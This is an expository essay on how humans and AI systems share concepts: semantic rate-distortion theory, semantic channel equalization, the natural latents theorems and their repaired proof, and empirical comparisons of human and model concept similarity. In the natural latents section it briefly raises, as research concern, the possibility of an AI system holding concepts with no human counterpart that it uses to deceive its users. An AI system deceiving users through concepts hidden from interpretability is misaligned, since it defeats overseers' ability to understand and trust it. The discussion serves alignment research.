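In a worked example from Xu's *Semantic Rate—Distortion Theory* (2026), the sender knows four links (a to b, a to c, b to c and c to d) and four paths, all of which follow from the links. Xu calls the links the core, meaning a set of facts from which the rest follow and none of which can be left out. Picking out one of the eight facts takes 3 bits, but picking out one of the four core facts takes only 2. Xu calculates the long-run average more exactly, multiplying the probability that a message is a core fact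 by the entropy of the core facts. If all eight facts are equally likely, this is 1/2 × 2, or 1 bit per message.

These low figures depend on what counts as success. Xu accepts any reconstruction that leaves the set of possible conclusions unchanged. When the sender transmits "a path leads from a to d", the receiver may therefore output "a link leads from a to b", since the path follows from the other facts. This criterion suits two databases that need to stay consistent, but not someone who has asked whether she can get from a to d.

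Deduction also takes time. The path from a to d takes two rounds of deduction from the links, so a receiver with time for only one round would need the sender to state that path. Xu derives a trade-off between the number of rounds a receiver can carry out and the number of bits it needs, and reports tests with up to 24,000 base facts. The theory assumes that both sides apply the same rules. People often fail to notice what follows from facts they already know, so a person may need to be told a fact they could have deduced.

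### When the receiver cannot express the fact

One receiver in Xu's example has no entry for the link from a to c, but it has a link from d to a that the sender lacks. The receiver can still infer that a path leads from a to c through b, but it cannot express that there is a direct link.

Xu measures fidelity by dividing the number of conclusions both sides can draw by the number that at least one side can draw. If the missing link were the only difference, fidelity would be 9 out of 10. The extra link lowers it further because it completes a circle, so the receiver concludes that every place can be reached from every other. The sender can draw 10 conclusions and the receiver 20, but they share only 9, so fidelity is 9 out of 21, or about 43%.

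Full fidelity is possible if and only if everything in the sender's core follows from what the receiver holds, and everything extra that the receiver holds follows from what the sender holds. Xu shows that when one message goes to many receivers, the communication required doesn't grow with the number of receivers if all of them have the sender's core in their vocabularies. If a receiver lacks part of the core, no coding scheme can make up for it.

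In this model, an agent can express only the facts it holds, so ignorance looks more permanent than it is in conversation. A person who doesn't know about the link from a to c can be told about it, because she has words for "link", "a" and "c" and can combine them. Xu's limit applies to people only when no combination of their existing concepts expresses the message. The theory's remedy is to add the missing core to the receiver's vocabulary beforehand, much as one might teach a person words for concepts she lacks.

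### Learning a map between two machines' codes

Two machines can also have all the distinctions they need but represent them differently. Engineers use equalizers to undo regular distortions in a radio link, and *Semantic Channel Equalizer* (2023) extends the idea to differences between learned codes. According to *Soft Partitioning of Latent Space for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2024), such differences are likely between systems trained separately, even if they have the same architecture, training data and objective.

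Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024), in *Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*, studied mismatched meanings using a scout that looks for treasure on a grid. The sender sees the grid and transmits two numbers that mark a point on a plane. The scout receives the point with some noise and moves right, down, left or up. Each system has learned to divide the plane into regions, each with its own meaning. If the sender and the scout trained separately, a point in the sender's "left" region may lie in the scout's "up" region.

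The equalizer converts the sender's point into one that the scout should read correctly. It has a simple transformation for each pair of regions, learned with optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution of points onto another while moving the points as little as possible. Hüttebräucker and colleagues score each transformation by the share of the source region it carries into the target region. A score of 1 means that every message from the source region gets the intended reading, and 0 means that none does.

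They tried two ways of choosing a transformation. The first matches meanings by sending each region to its counterpart. The second matches actions by choosing whatever reading is likely to produce a good move, even if the scout misunderstands the message. Both performed nearly as well as systems that shared a language, and matching actions led the scout to the treasure in fewer steps.

*Pragmatic Goal-Oriented Communications under Semantic-Effectiveness Channel Errors* (2024) reports related experiments showing that a noisier link can unexpectedly improve performance when the codes don't match and the receiver always reacts to a given point in the same way. The noise occasionally pushes a message into the right region. For example, a scout that consistently reads "left" as "right" would keep making the same mistake unless noise sometimes changed the message.

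More recent equalizers work directly on the long lists of numbers inside neural networks. They learn from semantic pilots, pairs of codes that the two systems produce for the same item. Suppose each code is a single number, and the sender's codes 1 and 3 correspond to the receiver's 8 and 4. The rule y = 10 − 2x fits both pairs, so the equalizer turns a new code of 2 into 6. In practice no rule fits every pair exactly, so *RIS-aided Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization* (2025) uses either linear maps or neural networks to minimise the average distance between the two systems' codes. The map can sit at the sender, at the receiver or partly at each, as *Semantic Channel Equalization Strategies for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2025) explains. *Latent Space Alignment for AI-Native MIMO Semantic Communications* (2025) also compresses the codes while aligning them, so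 they need fewer transmissions over a multi-antenna radio link.

Equalization can correct a mismatch in how two sides encode the same concepts, but it cannot supply a concept that one side lacks. If the sender has five regions where the receiver has two, any map from the five to the two must merge some of them. Equalization also requires access to both sides' codes for the same examples. Engineers can read these codes from two neural networks, but a person using a chatbot provides only words and actions, which reveal much less about how she represents a situation.

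### Does she need all five kinds of milk?

So far, the bit count has included every distinction that the sender makes and the receiver lacks, but the receiver may not need them all. If the woman always finishes a bottle on the day she opens it, she doesn't need to distinguish milk that is good for days from milk that is about to turn. If the milk smells fine, she has to decide whether to drink it or pour it away, and if it smells sour, whether to bake with it or pour it away. One light, green for "use it" and red for "pour it away", is enough in both cases. With five equally likely states, the average information she needs falls from 1.35 bits to 0.95.

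Nixon proposes a similar reduction, merging classes if the difference between them changes neither the best action nor its value by more than a small amount. Merging can never raise the rate and might lower it a lot, but finding out which classes can be merged is still an open problem. Matching actions worked in the treasure hunt, which also suggests that full agreement on meaning is often unnecessary.

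However, someone has to judge which distinctions affect the decision. In the treasure hunt, the equalizer relied on the receiver's estimates of how good each move was, so poor estimates would have led to poor translations. A household robot would have to estimate what the woman values. If it merged "good for days" with "about to turn" because she usually finishes the bottle, it would fail her on the day she wanted to save some for the weekend.

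How much detail she needs also depends on whether she is following the robot's advice or checking it. "Pour it away" is enough to act on, but gives her no way to notice a faulty sensor. To check the advice, she needs some of the detail behind it, such as "contaminated, though it smells fine", even if she would do the same thing on hearing "rotten".

If one bottle in a thousand is contaminated, an efficient code can report whether each bottle is contaminated using only about 0.01 bits per bottle, averaged over many bottles. A code that never mentioned contamination would be wrong about only one bottle in a thousand, so omitting contamination would barely raise the measured distortion if all errors counted equally. The distortion measure therefore has to reflect how much each confusion would harm her, as well as how often it happens.

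## When one agent's concepts can be expressed in another's

In the milk example, each of the robot's five states corresponded to one of the woman's two smells, so translating the robot's concepts into hers only required merging some of them. Merging is often not enough, because two agents can predict the same observations equally well and still explain them in different terms. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes Alice, who treats a list of numbers as rolls of a loaded die, and Bob, who models the same numbers with a large, complicated neural network. They make the same predictions about the next number, but Alice's model includes the die's bias, which has no obvious counterpart among the activations in Bob's network.

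The bias is a latent variable, which Alice never observes directly but uses to explain what she does observe. Two agents can make the same predictions using different latents, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when Alice can be certain, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that hers is a function of his. Anyone who knew his latent could then work out hers.

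Their answer is also relevant to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that many different kinds of minds in the same environment will form roughly the same concepts.

### Mediation and redundancy

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe, such as the first hundred numbers on the list and the next hundred. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on observables, meaning they assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, but they can disagree about anything else.

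Each agent's latent, Λ, must also explain everything that the two parts have in common. Someone who already knows Λ then learns nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁:

I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0

This condition is called mediation. The die's bias satisfies it because someone who knows the bias can't predict the next hundred rolls any better by seeing the first hundred.

The other condition, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out the latent:

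H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bike's colour, which any small patch of a photograph of the bike reveals. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

Suppose the woman keeps one shopping list on the fridge and another on her phone, each with eight boxes to tick. The first four boxes always match, because her phone copies them from the fridge. She fills in the other four separately on each list, and every box is equally likely to be ticked or not. The pattern of the first four boxes, which carries 4 bits, is a natural latent because either list shows it (redundancy) and it accounts for everything the lists have in common (mediation). The complete fridge list also satisfies mediation, but it fails redundancy because the phone doesn't show which of the fridge list's last four boxes are ticked. The first box alone satisfies redundancy,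 but it doesn't explain why the next three match.

### Why natural latents translate

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that a latent satisfying mediation determines every latent satisfying redundancy. If Λ satisfies mediation, X₁ and X₂ vary independently once Λ is fixed. If Λ′ satisfies redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each give the value of Λ′ on their own. Two independent variables can always give the same value only if that value never varies, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′. In the shopping-list example, whatever explains the match between the two lists has to contain the four shared boxes.

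The guarantee holds if Alice's latent is natural. Her latent then satisfies redundancy, and Bob's satisfies mediation by assumption, so his determines hers, though it may also contain much other information. If both latents are natural, each determines the other, and they differ only in form, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

The second theorem adds that no other kind of latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation, including X₁ itself, the fridge list. X₁ qualifies trivially, because someone who already knows it can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If Bob uses the fridge list as his latent, he must be able to work out Alice's latent from it. He could also use the phone list, so he must be able to work out her latent from that too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

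The proof assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. Otherwise a concept that always has the same value would also pass, since anyone can work out a constant. The theorem also covers only what Alice can be sure of whichever concept Bob uses. If her concept is the whole fridge list, translation works when Bob happens to use the whole list too, but if he uses only the shared boxes, he can't reconstruct her other four.

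*Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the result to the die and the network. If a researcher finds activations that mediate between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If certain activations can be estimated from either hundred alone, the bias must contain all the information they carry, though they might track only how often the die shows a 1 or a 2. Activations that meet both conditions carry the same information as the bias, whatever form they take.

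### Two thousand coin flips

Real latents rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorems allow for errors. Let ε_med be the information that the two parts still share once someone knows Λ, and ε_red the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that either part leaves. The first theorem then becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell work this out for an example in which Carol has a coin of unknown bias and initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority side in the first 1,000 flips.

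Given the bias, the first batch doesn't help predict the second, so ε_med is zero. The first batch shows Λ′ exactly. The second usually shows it too, but a nearly fair coin can give mostly heads in one batch and mostly tails in the other. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. A rough estimate gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so there is real doubt only when the coin is within 0.03 of fair. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit, which gives an average of 0.06 bits.

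The bound is therefore 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The first batch leaves no uncertainty, so counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. Someone who knows the bias actually has about 0.04 bits of uncertainty left, out of the 1 bit that the majority side contains.

The reverse doesn't hold, because someone who knows only that heads came up more often can't tell whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. The two batches share nearly 4 bits of information, and the majority side accounts for just under 1 of them. The majority side satisfies redundancy well but mediation badly, so it is not a natural latent.

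### Temperature, and when no natural latent exists

The temperature of a gas is an intuitive example of a natural latent. Take a sealed box of gas that has settled to an even temperature, and divide it into chunks that are small but still contain a great many molecules. Measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, a property called redundancy. Because the molecules move chaotically, someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of another that isn't too close to it, a property called mediation. A robot might simulate the box in terms that no physicist would recognise, but if it predicts the chunks as well as a physicist does and has a latent that explains what distant chunks have in common, that latent must contain the temperature.

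The same reasoning applies when part of a system's state almost certainly stays the same over a long period while the rest loses information about its initial state. The part that lasts is then approximately a natural latent between the system's initial and final states.

The error bounds depend on how one divides the observations into parts. The bias of a die is a natural latent over 1,000 rolls, since any 999 of them give nearly the same estimate, but the proven bound on the error grows with the number of parts. Treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other gives much tighter bounds.

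Many pairs of observations have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that shared value is fixed. Suppose two smoke detectors each report yes or no, equally often, and disagree 11% of the time. The only functions of the two that always agree are constants, which explain none of the half bit of information the detectors share. A copy of the first detector's output explains all of it, but someone who sees only the second detector is left with half a bit of uncertainty about that copy. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) point out in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that constants and copies are available for any pair of observations, so the error never has to exceed the information the two share or the uncertainty that remains about one given the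 other, whichever is smaller. For these detectors, both amounts are half a bit. If each detector instead took a hundred readings of the same fire, with independent errors, their majority verdicts would almost always match, and the verdict would be a good approximate natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that minds will often form natural latents where they exist, though the theorems don't show this. A natural latent is the smallest latent that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited storage or bandwidth has a reason to use it when predicting one part of the world from another. It is also the largest latent that satisfies redundancy, so a system that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs has a reason to track it. This makes the natural abstraction hypothesis plausible, and comparisons of trained networks provide some evidence for it, but it is still unproven.

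### What the guarantee leaves open

Alice and Bob must divide the world into the same parts before they can compare latents. Wentworth is willing to assume that different agents will agree on which things are near each other in space and time, which would supply the parts. But a woman and a robot looking at a kitchen table from opposite sides receive different raw images. Their observations match only after each converts the image into a description that doesn't depend on viewpoint. Critics of the approach suggest that people form such descriptions largely because they need to talk to one another. If so, a system trained only to predict its own camera feed would be less likely to form them.

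The agents must also make the same predictions about observables. The theorems still hold when mediation and redundancy are only approximately satisfied, but not always when the agents' predictions differ slightly. This limitation matters most for an AI system that predicts better than people do. A variant of the theory, in which each agent uses the shortest program that reproduces its data, does allow small differences in predictions.

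Exact agreement is easier for a small part of the world. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* observes that AI systems can learn from variables that humans can't learn much from. The reply is that the human and the AI system can learn from different sources, and disagree elsewhere, as long as they make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. The guarantee then covers only latents that explain what X₁ and X₂ have in common. The commenter reasonably worries that this leaves room for deception, since a system could share all the concepts needed to explain two camera images and still have others that affect what it does.

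A translation that is guaranteed to exist can also be hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents would still have to do "the hard work of figuring out which words refer to natural latents". Even in a single network, the theorem shows only that the information is present. If Bob's latent were an encrypted copy of the fridge list, it would determine the shared boxes, but Alice would need the key to read them.

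Much of what people care about may leave too little trace in ordinary sensor data for the theorem to guarantee a translation. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, human values concern latent variables in people's own models of the world. People cared about friends, beautiful trees and pantomimes long before anyone knew about the quantum fields that make them up. An AI system that pursues human goals therefore needs the corresponding concepts. The theorem can guarantee a translation of "friend" only if two separate parts of the data both sides observe each reveal who is a friend. A camera in the kitchen may record every visit without showing whether the woman was glad of the company.

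### A broken proof and its repair

No finite number of flips reveals a coin's exact bias, so the bias satisfies redundancy only after rounding. A weaker version of the condition avoids this problem. It requires only that someone who has seen X₁ learns nothing more about Λ from X₂, and vice versa:

I(Λ;X₂|X₁) = I(Λ;X₁|X₂) = 0

Researchers use "stochastic natural latent" for a latent that satisfies both this condition and mediation, and "deterministic natural latent" for one that satisfies the original conditions. In one reader's example, a mirror fogs up and skin gets goose pimples depending on the temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the skin from the mirror, and someone who has looked at the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, but it isn't a deterministic one because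 neither the mirror nor the skin reveals it exactly. Whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs is a deterministic natural latent, but only if fog and goose pimples occur over about the same range.

Deterministic latents give the translation guarantee, but stochastic ones are easier to look for in data. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that wherever an approximate stochastic latent exists, an approximate deterministic one exists too. They announced a proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. Harwood and Gillen later found that one step in the proof could introduce an unbounded error. The flaw doesn't affect the two translation theorems, which use the deterministic conditions throughout.

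Harwood and Gillen couldn't repair the proof but found numerical evidence for the conjecture. When X₁ and X₂ each had two possible values, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. Searches with three values each found ratios of about 1.79.

In August 2026, Lorell proved the conjecture with the help of AI models, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The proof shows that the ratio is at most 1,771 for any two observations with finitely many values. Other contributors have since reduced the limit to 96, and one has extended the result to any number of observations, again with AI help. The best possible limit is at least 1.95. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a limit of 2 would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.02 bits, but a limit of 96 guarantees only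 that the error is at most 0.96 bits, which may be too much to be useful.

A related theory by Sam Eisenstat, which Abram Demski introduces in *Condensation* (2025), allows for concepts that nest inside one another. Demski notes that its goals and methods closely resemble those of work on natural latents. The theory assigns each group of observations a separate latent for whatever that group shares. On a shelf with several sets of cups, one latent might describe the glaze of a single set, and another the style that all the sets have in common. In a good set of latents, those that apply to any group of cups should contain little more information than the cups themselves. If two agents both reach the minimum amount of information for every group, each agent's latent for a group, together with the broader latents above it, determines the other agent's. Natural latents are the special case with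 a single shared level.

### Words as labels for latents

Wentworth and Lorell's earlier essay, *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (2024), proposes that a word can refer to the same thing in two minds because it labels a latent that both already have.

The argument starts from how quickly children learn words, often from a handful of examples. Suppose a child sees images made of a million black or white dots. There are 2 to the power of a million possible images, and in principle a word could apply to any collection of them. Picking out one collection would take 2 to the power of a million bits, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. Children must therefore treat only a few collections as likely meanings. The number of possible meanings can be as large as we like, provided adult and child find the same few likely.

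*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly describes teaching another agent the concept of an avocado by sending a small seed of the concept rather than the set of all avocados. The seed grows into the right concept because both agents live in the same world.

Wentworth and Lorell tested part of the idea on four measurements from each of about 150 iris flowers. They ran a standard clustering program twice from different starting points, to stand in for two agents. Each run sorted the flowers into groups, and a flower's group label carried about 1.57 bits of information. Knowing a flower's label in one run left about 0.22 bits of uncertainty about its label in the other. With groups this similar, one named flower from each group would be enough to teach the word for that group. However, the test was an easy one because both runs used the same program and the same data.

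For everyday objects, Wentworth and Lorell only sketch an argument. Their example is a simulation that tracks every particle of a teacup. The cup keeps its shape, so the shape can be worked out from the particles at any one moment. If the cup moves about randomly for long enough, its shape is also the only thing about its earlier state that helps predict its later state. Shape is therefore approximately a natural latent between distant moments. If the shape is already known, the cup's path through space can be worked out from the path of any one particle, so the cup's path is a natural latent between particles. They guess that nouns such as "teacup" refer to clusters of similar shapes, and verb phrases such as "free fall" to clusters of similar paths.

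They acknowledge large gaps in this account. It doesn't specify which features an agent should use to group shapes or paths, and this choice determines which ones count as similar. When several objects are in view, it treats all their shapes as a single latent variable. It also leaves out adjectives, adverbs and objects that bend.

### "Behind", "salient" and "butterfingers"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that one can describe the latents behind words without describing how a human brain learns. "Behind" implies someone looking at a scene from a particular place, and "salient" implies someone who can focus on one thing at a time. "Contaminate" implies preferences. A gas sensor can count the bacteria in milk, but calling the milk contaminated also implies that someone doesn't want them there. Byrnes adds "too much", which depends on norms, and "butterfingers", which requires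 the listener to see an analogy between clumsy hands and greasy ones. He also argues that words such as "edge" and "dappled" depend on how the human visual system processes images.

Wentworth accepts some of these examples more than others. Researchers found features like "edge" and "dappled" in image-recognition networks early on, so such words may require vision but not a human brain. He thinks the same is probably true of "behind". He suspects that "salient" can be explained by describing an attentional spotlight, without modelling most of human learning. Another commenter suggests that something is salient when some measure of it is much further from zero than the same measure of the things around it. For example, squirrels stand out to someone who was once attacked by one, because that person thinks squirrels are far more likely to attack than trees or computers are.

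Wentworth finds the objection stronger for words that involve values, such as "contaminate" and "much". A very different mind might still form these concepts to predict people, but he concedes that it would probably have to model a lot of human learning to do so. He also acknowledges that analogies are a large part of language and hard to handle without a general account of analogy. He called the list some of the most useful criticism he had received in four years of work on natural abstractions.

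The sketch of shapes and paths therefore seems most promising for physical objects and their movements, and least promising for the words people use to say what they want. A robot could share its owner's concept of a teacup from geometry alone, but "the good cup" depends on her family's customs, and "too hot" on what she finds comfortable.

Another criticism is that the theory is about latents that two minds can share, so it explains little about concepts that only the AI has. If a key step in an AI system's reasoning uses a concept with no human counterpart, a researcher who translates everything else still doesn't understand the system, and may have missed the part that deceives its users. Wentworth thinks there is a substantial chance that AI systems will use many such concepts, and largely agrees that, if they do, these concepts will be the hardest part of the technical problem.

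## How similar human and AI concepts are when measured

Whether AI systems form the same concepts as people is partly an empirical question. Researchers can't directly compare a person's concept of a cup with a model's, because one is in a brain and the other is a list of numbers, but they can compare how the person and the model relate cups to other things. For example, if a person judges a cup to be more like a mug than like an apple, researchers can test whether the model does too.

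### Two scores for the same kitchen

Representational similarity analysis expresses the similarity between human and AI concepts as a number. In the version that Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) describe in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, each side rates the similarity of every pair of items, and the researcher correlates the two sets of ratings. Distances between embeddings can replace ratings, so the method works for almost any two systems.

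Suppose the woman and her robot each rank the six possible pairs of a cup, a mug, a kettle and an apple from most to least similar.

| Pair | Woman's rank | Robot's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and mug | 1 | 1 |
| Mug and kettle | 2 | 3 |
| Cup and kettle | 3 | 2 |
| Cup and apple | 4 | 5 |
| Mug and apple | 5 | 4 |
| Kettle and apple | 6 | 6 |

With d for the difference in rank and n for the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

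1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 ≈ 0.89

where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which items are closest to each other. For the woman, the kettle is closest to the mug and the apple to the cup. For the robot, the kettle is closest to the cup and the apple to the mug. Both place the cup and the mug closest to each other, so they share the nearest neighbour of two items out of four, or 50%. If each item has k neighbours among n items, two unrelated systems overlap by k/(n − 1) on average, which is 33% here (k = 1, n = 4). The same rankings therefore look nearly identical on one measure and not much better than chance on the other.

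### Which is the odd one out?

The largest comparisons use a simpler task, in which a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides context for judging how similar the other two are. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), tomato and milk go together when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when the third object is wine.

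That collection has grown to 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects. Researchers summarised the judgments by giving each object 66 numbers, one for each dimension, such as how strongly it relates to animals or how red it is. They calculate the similarity of two objects by multiplying the objects' numbers on each dimension and adding the products.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected the same number of judgments from each of two models. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw pictures. Objects could be sorted into 18 categories using the 66 dimensions derived from each set of judgments, with an accuracy of 87% for people, 83% for ChatGPT and 78% for Gemini. Animals, food, electronics and transport appeared as dimensions in all three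 sets. Several colours and shapes, such as red, white and tubular, appeared only in the human set, and the models had some narrower dimensions, such as headwear and livestock. A missing dimension doesn't prove that the concept is missing, because, as Du and colleagues point out, people can recognise vegetables but may treat them as part of a broader food dimension.

Results also depend on how researchers measure a model's concepts. When Du and colleagues asked the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to pick the odd one out, the resulting similarities correlated 0.70 with people's, while distances between the model's embeddings correlated only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two methods gave 0.51 and 0.49. A model can evidently use distinctions that simple distances between its embeddings don't show. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tested embeddings against human comparisons and found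 that text-only embedding models agreed with people 57% to 69% of the time and multimodal ones 52% to 57%.

The measured similarity between human and AI concepts can depend on how the task is posed. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) derived concept maps from an early language model in several ways. When the model compared three items at a time, its map accounted for 80% of the variation in the human map from the same task. When it rated the similarity of pairs, its map accounted for 51%.

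In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 open models on 128 of the objects, using 35,000 judgments from each model. They rotated, resized and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible, then measured how much of the human map it explained. Models trained to follow instructions matched the human map clearly better than models without that training, while parameter count and training on images made little difference. Some of the advantage may come from understanding the question, since the models had to answer in words.

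Training a model on human judgments makes its choices more like people's, but they still often differ. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, identified which of the 66 dimensions contributed most to each human choice and had a language model write a justification based on that. They then trained three sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on the choices and justifications together. On 453,642 new triplets, the trained models matched the human choice 56% to 57% of the time.

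Guessing would score 33%. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from people's disagreements with each other that no method could exceed about 68%. The trained models are therefore about two thirds of the way from guessing to that limit, while the 66 numbers derived from people's own choices reach 64%. The justifications were also reconstructed from millions of pooled answers, so a model that learns them has not necessarily learned why any particular person chose as they did.

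### Closer on cows and goats than on cows and phones

Ogg and colleagues tested some newer models on words. Eight people had rated the relatedness of every pair among 67 things, and each model rated the same pairs in 24 separate runs. The table gives the correlations between average human and average model ratings. It includes GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a single fixed embedding, for comparison.

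| Model | All pairs | Same category | Different categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Llama-4 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| GloVe | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Every model's ratings matched people's more closely for pairs from the same category, like cow and goat, than for pairs from different categories, like cow and phone. The better models rated most pairs from different categories as almost unrelated, while people still saw some connections.

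Correlations between two people's ratings ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. GPT-5-mini's higher score isn't directly comparable, because it is a correlation between two averages, and averaging removes individual quirks. The highest correlation between a single model run and a single person was 0.65, equal to the highest between two people. Ratings from repeated runs of the best models were also far more alike than the eight people's ratings. A high correlation with the average of eight people doesn't show how well a household robot would match the particular woman it serves.

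Models agreed with people slightly less when rating pictures instead of words. GPT-5-mini's ratings of words correlated 0.75 with similarities that people had judged from images, while its ratings of pictures of the same things correlated 0.62 or 0.69, depending on the pictures. Models did better when they first described each picture and then compared the descriptions.

### Robins, penguins and the information bottleneck

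A word like "bird" is useful partly because it ignores differences between birds. The information bottleneck is a way to calculate how much a summary should ignore. Let X be the item, Z the summary and Y whatever one needs to know. The best summary minimises

I(X;Z) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the item, the second is the number of useful bits, and β sets how much weight the second term gets. If Y is whether to use the milk, the robot's red or green light is a good Z because it keeps only the answer.

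*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea to compare human categories with the embeddings of more than 40 language models. The human data came from classic psychology studies of the 1970s and covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is of its category.

The researchers clustered each model's embeddings with k-means, which tries to minimize the spread within each cluster. They scored how well the clusters matched human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models scored about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

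Agreement was weaker within categories. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, for example. For most models, such typicality ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with how close the embedding of the item ("robin") was to that of its category ("bird").

The size of the category agreement is uncertain. Shani and colleagues report an average score of about 0.45 for static embeddings, the ones a model starts from before it considers any context, but none of the static scores for individual models in their appendix table is above 0.29. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scores below 0.04 on all three sets of items.

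### A contest that people can hardly win

The paper's most striking claim is that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do, at the cost of nuance. It rests on a score for any grouping C of the items X:

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group)

Lower is better, and Shani and colleagues set β to 1. The clusters from every model scored lower than the human categories.

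However, the second term measures distances in the model's embedding space, and k-means forms groups that keep those distances small. Suppose a model places four words on a line, with "cup" at 0, "plate" at 1, "tea" at 3 and "rice" at 4. K-means puts cup with plate and tea with rice, so every word is 0.5 from the centre of its group and the average squared distance is 0.25. People who sort the words into drinking and eating put cup with tea and plate with rice. Every word is then 1.5 from the centre of its group, and the average squared distance is 2.25. I(X;C) is 1 bit for both groupings because each has two groups of two, so the model's grouping scores 1.25 and the human one scores 3.25.

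In this example, people group the words by what they are used for. They compress no less, but the score penalises them because the model's line doesn't represent use. The original information bottleneck avoids this problem by measuring how much information the groups keep about Y, a variable specified separately from the embedding. Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such variable and use closeness within groups instead. The score also adds bits to squared distances, so doubling every coordinate would quadruple the distance term without changing any concept.

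The choice of embedding also affects the typicality result. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed embedding, had correlations of 0.35 to 0.44 with human typicality ratings. The text encoder of the image model CLIP reached 0.53 on the smallest set of items. Large models such as Llama 3.1 probably contain at least as much information about birds as Word2Vec does, but in a form that the distance between two embeddings doesn't reveal. Shani and colleagues didn't prompt the models to rate how typical a penguin is, and Du and colleagues' results for Qwen2-VL suggest that doing so could give a different result. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that distances between embeddings reflect broad categories better than they reflect typicality.

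### What models call blue

Colour is a convenient test because a researcher can show a person and a vision-language model the same patch. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 111 patches that are good examples of a basic colour, the models gave the human name 83% to 100% of the time. On a full set of 330 patches, which includes pale and intermediate shades, accuracy fell to 64% to 83%. The reference names for the full set came from two computational models of human colour naming, so some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the reference names.

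The researchers also let the models name 957 colours freely, 100 times each. All the models shared 21 terms, which made up about two thirds of the answers. But GLM4.1V called a wide range of shades simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished light and dark blue but was less consistent about which shade got which name. Tests in nine languages showed a strong bias towards English and Chinese.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) compared how GPT-4, 103 English speakers and 51 Russian speakers named colours. Each chose from 15 names, and GPT-4 was given the colours as numerical codes. GPT-4 reproduced some of the differences between the two languages, though its match with English speakers was imperfect.

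Machines can also communicate well using colour categories unlike people's. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks on about 12,400 human colour names, then had them play a game in pairs in which one named a colour and the other picked it out. Playing improved their accuracy, but their categories drifted away from human ones. In human languages, any shade between two greens is normally also green, but the networks' "green" had gaps because each pair could settle on private conventions. Networks that had to play with many partners kept more regular categories, and those that had also seen more examples of rare colour words during training had the most human-like categories.

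### Do all models converge?

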